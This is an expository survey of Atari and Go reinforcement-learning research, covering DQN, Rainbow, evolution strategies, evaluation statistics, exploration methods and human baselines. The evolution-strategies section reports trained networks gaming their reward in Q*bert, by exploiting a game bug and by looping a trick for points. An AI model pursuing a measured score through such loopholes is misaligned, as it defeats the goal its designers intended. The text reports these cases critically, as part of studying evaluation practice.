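DQN's designers, like AlphaZero's, gave their program a good deal of built-in structure. Its network applied the same filters across the whole screen and took a stack of four frames as input, both of which suit Atari games well. Scores fell sharply when Mnih and colleagues replaced the deep network with a single linear layer, but this doesn't show that deep learning was indispensable, because the linear layer had to work from raw pixels. The earlier linear learners in DeepMind's comparison had also played far less than DQN. A fairer test would give a linear learner features that build in the same assumptions as DQN's network, and the same amount of play.

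### Linear learning with features modelled on DQN

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, built such a rival. They began with the simplest of Bellemare's screen descriptions, which divides the screen into 224 tiles and records which of the 128 colours appear in each. They then added three things that DQN's network can represent:

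1. Relative position. A feature records, for example, that there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, wherever on the screen the pair happens to be.
2. Movement. Further features pair a colour on the current screen with a colour on the screen five frames earlier.
3. Objects. The program groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a "blob" and uses the positions of blobs in place of single pixels.

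The final feature set, Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, but only a small fraction of them ever occur. The learner was SARSA(λ), the same linear method that Bellemare and colleagues had used. Each version trained for 200 million frames, and the scores below are averages over 24 independent runs.

| Game | Relative position | With movement | With movement and blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
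| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Enduro | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Q\*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

Adding movement features raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. Adding blob features helped less consistently and halved the score in Asterix, perhaps because the program merged separate objects.

DeepMind had published only one training run of DQN per game, so Liang and colleagues compared it with both the middle and the best of their 24 runs. The middle run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games. The best run beat it in 32, but picking the best of 24 favours the linear learner. The middle run reached 75% of the human score, DeepMind's threshold, in 20 games, and DQN did so in 29. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. It needed much less computation, making between 56 and 300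 decisions a second on an ordinary processor, while DQN made about 5.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later ran both methods under the same rules on 60 games, with five runs of DQN and 24 of the linear learner. Each method came out ahead in an equal number of games, but DQN led in fewer than a fifth of the games after 10 million frames and caught up only at around 100 million.

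A good part of DQN's lead over the older linear learners came from longer training and from assumptions that a linear method could share. The network still mattered because it learned its own features from the pixels, whereas people designed Blob-PROST's features after seeing DQN succeed, to suit the flat colours and simple shapes of 1970s graphics. In 2015, deep learning mostly saved human labour. It also had more room to improve, as later versions of DQN showed.

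### Evolution strategies and the Q\*bert bug

The opposite experiment keeps the deep network and drops the learning rule. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, at OpenAI, used no Q-function, no replay memory and no information about when rewards arrive. Their program adds random noise to all the network's weights, plays a game, and notes the total score. After *n* such trials it moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

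$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

*F* is the score of a trial, ε its noise, σ the size of the noise and α the learning rate. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and σ is 0.1. The program tries 0.60 (ε = +1) and scores 30, then tries 0.40 (ε = −1) and scores 10. The sum of *F* × ε is 30 − 10 = 20, and dividing by the number of trials times σ, 2 × 0.1, gives 100. If α is 0.0001, the weight moves to 0.51. The real program does this for more than a million weights at once. It also ranks the scores and uses the ranks instead, so that a few extreme scores do not dominate.

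Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with A3C, a 2016 DeepMind method that trains a policy and a value function on many copies of a game in parallel. Evolution strategies did better in 23 of 51 games and worse in the other 28. The method used 1 billion frames per game against A3C's 320 million, but about the same amount of computation, because it skips the backward pass normally used to adjust a network's weights. Training took an hour on 720 processors.

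The results behind these totals varied widely from game to game. Evolution strategies scored 9.5 in Breakout, where A3C scored 552, and 11,200 in Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106. In Venture, which MuZero later failed at, they scored 760 against A3C's 19. The method failed at first with DeepMind's network design. In some games the randomly altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so no alteration looked better than another. A form of rescaling inside the network fixed this.

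Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, went further and used a method from the 1970s. It makes 798 noisy copies of the network, plays a game with each, and updates the network with an average of the noise from the best 50, in which better copies count for more. They ran it three times on each of eight games and compared the results with those of their own version of OpenAI's method. After the longer of two training periods, the older method was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairings and worse in 7.

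The most famous result from Chrabaszcz and colleagues was a bug in Q\*bert, a commercial game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. One trained network finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers did not know what caused the bug.

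The network could not trigger the bug reliably and scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Its average over all 30 was 263,242, a human-normalised score of about 1,400% using the human reference of 18,900 in DeepMind's 2013 paper. That figure alone does not show that the network usually played badly and sometimes exploited the bug. The other two runs, with identical settings, averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

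Another network had learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to win back the lost life, so the network repeated the trick over and over. This is legal but does little to advance the game. Both tricks were possible partly because the researchers did not clip rewards and let training games continue after a lost life. The year before, Machado and colleagues had warned more generally that an agent can maximise its score in some games by looping through small rewards and ignoring what a person would call the goal.

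### Rainbow: adding improvements to DQN

Several teams had published improvements to DQN, each tested mostly on its own. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) combined six of them in one agent and trained it on 57 games, with the same settings for every game. The agent's median human-normalised score was 223%, against 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, a twenty-eighth of the usual number.

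They then removed each addition in turn. The table sets the results beside the median scores of earlier programs that had used the addition.

| Addition | What it does | Median of an earlier program with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects DQN's overestimates | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritised replay | Replays records with large errors more often | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
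| Dueling network | Estimates the value of the situation and the advantage of each action separately | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change |
| Multi-step learning | Counts several real rewards before relying on an estimate | – | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns, not only their average | 164% | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
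| Noisy networks | Explores through learned noise in the weights instead of random button presses | 118% | Smaller drop, with gains in some games |

Multi-step learning is the easiest to follow in numbers. Rainbow's version looks three decisions ahead:

$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s_3,a')$$

Suppose an untrained network values everything at zero, and a point arrives on the third step. DQN's target for the first step is 0, so credit for the point reaches that step only after several updates, moving back one step at a time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the three-step target is 0.99², or about 0.98, so the first decision gets credit from the first update. Hessel and colleagues tried one, three and five steps, and three worked best by the end of training.

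Double Q-learning alone had raised DQN's score from 79% to 117%, yet removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Rainbow's distributional part only allows returns between −10 and 10, and the true returns were often above 10. The program therefore tended to underestimate returns, which left little overestimation for double Q-learning to correct. An ablation measures what a part contributes alongside all the others, which may be very different from what it contributes alone.

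*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Rainbow as evidence that different improvements fix different faults and often complement each other. The ablations support this for four of Rainbow's six improvements. Hessel and colleagues wrote that all but one brought clear benefits, which is a little generous, because removing either double Q-learning or the dueling network made little difference to the median score.

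The total should also be treated with caution because the published results came from a single training run per game. In addition, Rainbow used Adam as its optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights), while DQN's 79% came from an earlier publication that used a different one. Later experiments showed that DQN improves significantly when it switches to Adam, so some of the gap between 79% and 223% is not due to the six ideas. The ablations don't have this problem, since all the versions used the same optimiser.

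### Programs that ignore the screen

An original Atari console has no source of random numbers. In the emulator, each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always leads to the same result. A program can therefore do well by memorising a sequence, without reacting to the screen.

Machado and colleagues tested the extent of this with a program they called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and the points that followed. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally trying a random change. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, the Brute beat the best learning program of the time in 45 of 55 games.

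Their remedy was sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the program's new action and repeats the previous one. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and two frames late about 5% of the time. This makes the joystick slightly sluggish for a player who watches the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. A sequence that changes direction 100 times would run with exactly the right timing about once in three trillion attempts.

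The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, without and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Linear | Linear, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
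| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its scores collapsed in every game, while DQN's barely changed. Over all 60 games, DQN and the linear learner did worse in only three (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). This is good evidence that DQN's scores did not come from memorised sequences. It also supports the doubts Mnih and colleagues raised in 2013 about evolved networks that played the same moves every time. When other researchers later added mild randomness, a network of that type trained without it did much worse, while one trained with it still performed well.

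### How test conditions move scores

Before sticky actions, researchers had tried other ways to prevent memorisation. DeepMind began each game with a random number of frames, up to 30, in which the program did nothing. This varies the starting point but leaves everything after it predictable, and in Freeway it has no effect at all. Other tests started the program at a random point in a game that a person had played. Under these "human starts", Rainbow's median fell from 223% to 153%. The ranking of the programs also changed. Distributional DQN led prioritised DQN by 164% to 140% with random waiting, but trailed it by 125% to 128% with human starts.

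The choice of start also makes the result for evolution strategies harder to interpret. Salimans and colleagues tested their networks after random waiting and compared them with the published A3C scores. Hessel and colleagues list a published median for A3C only under human starts, so the A3C scores probably came from human starts. These usually give lower scores, so the count of 23 wins and 28 losses probably overstates how well evolution strategies did against A3C.

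Machado and colleagues found many such differences in a literature of hundreds of papers, and several of them are built into DQN's own results:

- Loss of a life. Because a lost life ended DQN's training episodes, points won afterwards counted for nothing. This can teach a program to stay alive, but later work found that it can also hurt.
- Frame skip. Bellemare and colleagues repeated each action for five frames, and DeepMind for four. Some papers counted the skipped frames as training and others did not, a fourfold difference in what "50 million frames" means.
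- Available actions. DeepMind gave DQN only the joystick moves that do something different in each game, which is 8 of the 18 in Phoenix. With fewer actions to try, a program may learn faster.
- The reported score. DeepMind tested DQN every 4 million frames and reported the best version of the network, not the last. In Centipede the linear learner reached a high score early and then collapsed, and a report of the best version would hide the collapse.

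Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, ending an episode only when the game is over, and reporting the average of the last 100 training episodes at several points up to 200 million frames. They also wanted researchers to go back to tuning on a few games and testing on the rest.

Eight years later the differences remained, and some had become defaults in software libraries. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, examined the libraries that most researchers now use to run Atari games. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium continue an episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end it, so a researcher who changes library and keeps the default settings may also change the task. Castro trained DQN both ways, with five runs each, and found that the choice had a large effect on scores, as did the number of frames skipped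 and stacked. Evolution strategies are less sensitive to frame skip, at least in Pong, where Salimans and colleagues found that they learned equally fast with a skip of one, two, three or four.

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of games, because many papers use a subset to save computing time. Rainbow was ahead on some subsets and DQN on others. In the original experiments, DQN had learned better than Rainbow in only two of the 57 games, so the choice of games alone could hardly have reversed the order there. The implementations probably matter as well. Dopamine, which Castro used for the other experiments, has a version of Rainbow without double Q-learning, the dueling network or noisy networks, and its DQN can use Adam.

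### How many runs a ranking needs

Even with identical rules, two training runs of the same program give different scores, because the initial weights and the exploration are random. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that since DQN most prominent papers had used five runs or fewer. To measure the consequences, they trained five well-known programs 100 times each on every game in Atari 100k, a test with 26 games and about two hours of play in each. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a paper with so few runs would have reported.

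The medians varied so much that the published ranking of the programs was unreliable. The program DER, for example, may be better than OTR, whose published score was higher. Detecting a true improvement of 25% with the median took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took about 100. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For SPR, the best program, the typical median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 runs by about a third of SPR's supposed lead over the next-best program.

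Differences in scoring distorted comparisons as much as chance did. The paper that introduced the program CURL reported a kind of maximum score, while others reported the score at the end of training. It claimed that CURL beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER came out far above CURL.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed replacing the mean and the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose a program has eight human-normalised scores: 0, 10, 40, 60, 80, 120, 300 and 2,000. The mean is 326, mostly because of the last score, and the median is 70. The interquartile mean is the average of 40, 60, 80 and 120, which is 75. If the score of 40 drops to 0, the median stays at 70, but the interquartile mean falls to 67.5.

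They also wanted every such figure to come with a confidence interval. To calculate one, a computer draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the draw. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On Atari 100k this worked well with as few as 10 runs, but with 3 the interval was too narrow.

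On the full 200 million frames, the method made several supposed advances less clear. The interval for C51, the distributional method that Rainbow absorbed, overlapped substantially with DQN's when DQN was trained with Adam. M-IQN's reported median was higher than Rainbow's, but their intervals also overlapped. The programs' ranking also depended on which average was used.

These findings cast the most doubt on small differences. Chance variation of 10 or 20% cannot account for DQN's lead over the linear learners of 2013, which was tenfold or more in some games, or for most of Rainbow's gain over the original DQN. It can account for a large share of the smaller gains between DQN and Rainbow, each of which was the basis of a paper.

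Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubted that more careful statistics could fix the practice. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic problems, about 334,000 times for each combination, to get nearly exact true scores to check against. With few runs, the confidence intervals often did not contain the true score, and they advised against trusting intervals based on fewer than 100 runs per problem. Identifying the best algorithm took hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was better on almost every problem.

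The two recommendations, 10 runs and 100, conflict less than they seem to. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which a few extreme results can move, and normalised each program's score by the scores of the others, which adds uncertainty. They found that more test problems reduce the uncertainty, and Atari has more than 50 games, but they did not test Atari. By Agarwal and colleagues' estimate, five runs on the full set of games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so 100 runs would take about 55 years. Faster methods such as PQN have since cut this time considerably.

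### Is the Atari benchmark used up?

By 2025 many researchers considered Atari saturated. Programs had passed the human reference on average even with two hours of play, and further gains were hard to find. Castro conceded that the benchmark might have outlived its usefulness if the goal were to play Atari games well. But the goal is to find methods that work on other problems, and Castro argued that this requires researchers to know how a method behaves and why, which they cannot learn from a higher total score.

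On this view, the benchmark's age is an advantage, because reviewers know the games well enough to notice odd results. The games also come from outside the field, which was one reason for choosing them. Other researchers have added continuous joystick control, multiple players and partly hidden screens, and have made miniature versions that train quickly. Castro asked researchers to state every setting, report results game by game, and stop relying on a single average.

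The reply is convincing about the games but less convincing about whether lessons from them transfer. Castro offers no experiment in which an insight from Atari made a method work better elsewhere, and admits that most successful applications of reinforcement learning have needed a team of experts. The disagreement between libraries also weakens the claim that the field understands this benchmark well.

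Jordan and colleagues had reached a similar position by considering how much computation it takes to rank algorithms. They recommended "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, with benchmarks used later to check that the idea holds outside those experiments. In their example, an agent learns to reach one of two goals in a small grid of four rooms. They tested whether exploration methods improve its choices everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. Starting the agent in rarely visited places improved its choices over a much larger area. None of the methods came close to the correct values, which a ranking by score would not have revealed.

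Such experiments are less likely to settle which program is best, but they are affordable and can find faults in programs that score well. They were already fairly common by 2022. Of 144 experimental papers on reinforcement learning at that year's NeurIPS, a leading conference, Jordan and colleagues counted 131 that compared scores on benchmarks and 51 that tested how an algorithm worked.

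## Comparisons with human players

Whether a program is "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with, how long they had practised and what rules they played under. On Atari, the comparison was usually with a single person. In Go, the opponents were the best players in the world, but top players have improved since 2016, partly by studying the programs that beat them.

### One tester, two hours

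For the 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind's professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at normal speed and with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. The human score for each game was the average score across those episodes.

The rules were fair, but two hours is a short time to learn a video game. The human score has also changed from paper to paper. For Seaquest, DeepMind's 2013 paper gives a human score of 28,010, the 2015 paper gives 20,182, and later papers give 42,054.7. Rainbow scored 15,899, so its human-normalised score is 57%, 79% or 38%, depending on which human score is used. Only the 2015 score puts Rainbow above DeepMind's 75% threshold for "human-level" play.

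### World records and the SABER protocol

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that a program should beat the best people before anyone calls it superhuman. They replaced the tester's scores with human world records as the baseline. They also proposed test rules called SABER, which use sticky actions and all 18 joystick moves, give no signal when a life is lost, and let games continue past the usual time limit. The last rule matters because most researchers stopped games within 30 minutes, while a record attempt can take many hours.

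The formula stays the same, with the record in place of the tester's score. For Rainbow's published scores in four games, it gives these results:

| Game | Rainbow | Tester | World record | Against the tester | Against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% | 99.8% |
| Breakout | 417.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 1,444% | 48% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,380 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 76% | 1.8% |
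| Q\*bert | 33,818 | 13,455 | 2,400,000 | 253% | 1.4% |

Pong's highest possible score is 21, so the tester's score and the human record are close. In Q\*bert, Rainbow scored two and a half times as much as the tester but about a seventieth of the record.

Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow and an improved version under their own rules, and both had median scores of only a few per cent of the human records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) used published scores on 57 games to compare agents with both a human tester and the human records. Rainbow's median was 231% of the tester's score and 4.9% of the record. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) also charts Atari results on both scales.

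Human records are a harsh standard for reasons unrelated to skill at learning. A record is the best game anyone has played, often by someone who spent years on that title, whereas a program's score is an average over many games. Some records also depend on stamina, since a player who never dies can keep scoring until exhaustion. Still, the objection to the word "superhuman" holds, because the tester's scores can support only the claim that a program plays better than a capable beginner.

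### Minutes against weeks

The human tester had about two hours of practice on each game. DQN had 200 million frames per game, or about 924 hours of play, roughly 460 times as much. It also trained on each moment about eight times, using its replay memory.

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues compared how quickly people and an improved version of DQN learned to play Amidar, Frostbite, Stargunner and Venture. In about 15 minutes of play, people recruited online reached scores that took the program tens or hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, players did better still if they first read the manual or watched an experienced player for two minutes, but DQN has no way to use either kind of help.

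Frostbite became the main example in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* by Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017). The player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes, and scores nothing until they work out that landing on a floe earns points. After 924 hours of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the human tester's score. A later version reached 172%, but even the better programs learned slowly. One scored close to random play after five hours, reached 8% of the tester's score after 100 hours and finished at 83%. Two of the four researchers also tried the game. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and playing for 15 to 20 minutes, each had scored more in a single game than the tester's average of about 4,335 points.

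Lake and colleagues concluded that people and DQN learn different things. In their view, a person builds a model of the game's objects, including how they move and what they cause to happen, and can use it for new purposes. Somebody who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to touch every floe exactly once. DQN has learned only which button leads to more points, so it has to be retrained for each new goal. Lake and colleagues thought machines would need some of the knowledge that children have very early, such as an intuitive grasp of objects and of other people's intentions.

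The comparison could be called unfair, because the tester had a lifetime of seeing and moving, and probably years of other video games, before those two hours began, while DQN started from random weights. Lake and colleagues accepted this and used it to argue that, since people never learn a game from scratch, a method that always does so is a poor model of how people learn. They did not insist that the prior knowledge be innate.

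The published commentaries on the paper mostly argued about where such knowledge should come from. A group at DeepMind, including Botvinick and Hassabis, shared the paper's aim but wanted programs to learn their own models from experience with little hand-engineering. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues thought a program could gain useful prior knowledge by first learning many other tasks. Results on Frostbite can't resolve this disagreement about method, since both sides agree that DQN lacked the knowledge.

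In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They wrote a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a goal, then changed its appearance but not its rules. Some versions replaced familiar things such as ladders and spikes with plain coloured blocks. In others, things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, or the background hid which parts of the screen were objects. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when all of these clues were disguised.

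Recognising familiar objects such as ladders helped human players, but more general expectations mattered most: that the screen contains separate objects worth visiting, and that things that look the same behave the same. When the games were redrawn to remove these clues, most of the changes hardly affected a learning program, because it had never used the clues. A good part of the human advantage on Atari therefore comes from designers having drawn the games for people. Even in the hardest version, people learned far faster than a program of the time would have, so part of their advantage remains to be explained by better learning or exploration.

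Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) later built a program, EMPA, that assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds that interact when they touch. It learned 90 simple Atari-style games about as quickly as people did. EMPA received a list of the objects instead of pixels, so unlike DQN, it did not have to learn to interpret the screen. Its results support Lake and colleagues' view that such knowledge is valuable, but leave open whether a program can learn it from pixels.

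### Catching up on Atari 100k

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that gives programs the same amount of practice as the human tester. The test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, which is an hour and 51 minutes of play. The paper's program, SimPLe, learned to predict the next screen from the last four screens and the chosen action. It then trained its policy mostly inside this predicted game, which uses computation but no real play.

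| Program | Year | Mean human-normalised score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), is a version of MuZero. Two hours of play contain few rewards for MuZero's model to learn from, so EfficientZero also trains the model to predict, for each real action, the hidden state that the network computes from the next screen. The model can then learn from every frame, even when no points are scored. With this and two other changes, EfficientZero scored about as much as DQN had after 500 times as much play.

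BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without planning. It gives a descendant of DQN a much larger network and trains it far more on each moment of play. For every decision, BBF makes eight updates with 32 stored records each, so it uses each record about 256 times on average, compared with eight for DQN. Networks trained this hard on little data tend to stop improving, and BBF prevents this by partly resetting its weights at intervals.

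The BBF paper is subtitled *Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency*. BBF's interquartile mean of about 105% of the human score supports "human-level", but its median of 92% falls slightly short. Large wins on a few games raise the mean to 225%. The human score is still that of the tester with two hours of practice.

Kaiser and colleagues picked the 26 games because existing programs could already learn them. Montezuma's Revenge and Venture are not on the list. Since 2019 dozens of teams have tuned their methods on the same 26, so BBF's two hours of play per game do not include its designers' extensive experience with those games.

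With those reservations, the speed gap that Lake and colleagues described has mostly closed on this test. The programs closed it without built-in objects or intuitive physics, so the critics of Lake and colleagues' proposal have the stronger argument on this point. But the programs learn by going over the same two hours of play hundreds of times, quite unlike a person, and none of them can take up a new goal in Frostbite when asked. More recent work has continued SimPLe's approach of training inside a learned model. TWISTER (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reached a mean of 162% that way, still behind BBF.

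### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, random exploration hardly ever finds a reward, so using rewards more efficiently does not help. DQN averaged zero points, while the human tester averaged 4,367.

Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, explain why Montezuma's Revenge is hard for DQN and easy for people. A person on a ladder presses only up and down, because they know how real ladders work, while DQN tries all 18 actions. In Pong or Breakout, a program that does nothing soon loses points or lives, so it learns to move. In Montezuma's Revenge, standing still has no penalty and fills the replay memory with useless records.

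To address this, the researchers started each training episode from one of 100 moments saved from a human player's game and cut each episode to 30 seconds. Some of those moments are close to a reward, so the program can find it by chance and work backwards from there. The program did substantially better than random play and earlier methods. But it was also tested from the same saved positions, so its scores are not comparable with those of a player who starts from the beginning.

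Other researchers rewarded the program for seeing something new. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated how often the program had met a given screen, using a model of which screens are likely. They then added a bonus to the game's reward:

$$r^+ = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat{N}(s) + 0.01}}$$

Here *N̂* is the estimated count and β is 0.05. The bonus is 0.5 for a screen never seen before and 0.005 for one seen 100 times. DQN visited 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level with the bonus and two without it.

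Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) developed at OpenAI, replaces counting with a prediction error. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to copy its outputs. The second network's error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so it serves as the bonus. The method averaged 8,152 points, above the human reference, without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Training took about two billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed.

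The highest scores came with other kinds of help:

| Method | Average score | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | None beyond the bonus; about 2 billion frames |
| Learning from one demonstration (2018) | 74,500 | One recorded human game, and the ability to restart from any point in it |
| Go-Explore (2019) | Over 43,000 | Saving and restoring the game |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge (2019) | Over 650,000 | The same, plus the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held |
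| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | None beyond bonuses; tens of billions of frames |

Salimans and Chen (2018) obtained the result from a demonstration by starting the program just before the end of the recorded game, then moving the starting point back each time the program matched the recorded score. This kept a reward within reach, as in Hosu and Rebedea's experiment, and the program eventually played the whole game from the start.

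Go-Explore, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), rests on a diagnosis of why bonuses run out. Once a program has used up the novelty near one place, it has no reason to go back there, even if unexplored territory lies just beyond. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive and works in two phases:

1. It shrinks every screen to a tiny, coarse picture, so that similar situations count as the same cell. It picks a cell from the archive, restores the emulator to that exact moment, and takes random actions from there. Any new cell goes into the archive, along with the best-scoring route to it.
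2. It takes the best routes it has found and trains a network on them by working backwards, much as Salimans and Chen did. The network learns to cope with random disturbances, which a fixed list of moves cannot do.

Restoring the game is a large advantage that human players do not have. *First return, then explore* (2021) showed that the program could also learn to return to a cell by playing. With the restoring method and game knowledge, the 2021 program averaged about 1.7 million points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. This is one of the few Atari results that meet Toromanoff's standard for "superhuman" on a hard game, and a person had to choose which facts about the game the program tracked.

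Agent57, from DeepMind, was the first program to score above the human reference on all 57 games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained one network to represent a family of policies. Some policies strongly favor novelty, while others only maximize the score. They also differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. A reward 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, counts for about 5% of its value with a discount of 0.997 per decision and about 90% with a discount of 0.9999. A simple controller tracks which policies score well in each game and uses those more often.

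Agent57 addressed games that had defeated every earlier program. Montezuma's Revenge requires exploration. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run, so a program that considers only near-term rewards cannot connect it to the turns that caused it. Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human tester's score. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed, whereas the tester learned the game in an afternoon. Measured against human world records, Agent57 had a median score of 44% and beat 18 records, according to Fan. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored twice as much as the tester but less than 1% of the record.

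### How professional Go changed

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, who were among the best players alive, so nobody could object that its human opponents were too weak. But the human standard in Go is not fixed, because after 2016 professionals began to study with programs stronger than themselves.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had a strong Go program estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move leaves a 55% chance and the player's leaves 52%, the player has lost three percentage points. A smaller average loss means better decisions.

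Professional Go players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were better than new moves had been before the programs arrived. The programs may have pushed players to leave traditional patterns and explore.

Since a Go program judged the moves, some of the gain could come from players copying programs. That is still an improvement, because the programs win. A more serious limitation is that the study compares periods and has no group of professionals who went without the software. Choi, Kang and colleagues looked more closely at the years around 2017, when a strong program became publicly available, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The gains were largest in the first 30 moves and among younger players. Players can prepare the opening at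 home more easily than the rest of the game, so at least some of the improvement was probably memorised. Younger players were presumably quicker to adopt the software.

In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that top professionals now memorise fewer long opening sequences and more of the principles behind the programs' choices. KataGo was especially useful for study because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, while earlier programs gave only the chance of winning.

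### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first and won the next two, by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 on 21 July. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap.

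With this handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move. KataGo, as White, received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Morse puts the total head start at about 18 points. The program rated Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean agency Yonhap. That estimate assumes that both sides go on to play like the program. Professionals do far worse with the same head start. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins roughly 90% of its casual games against them. Before the match, people in the Go world thought a single win would be a success for Shin.

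The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item, lists KataGo's hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model from 2020. AlphaGo had used 48 specialised chips against Lee.

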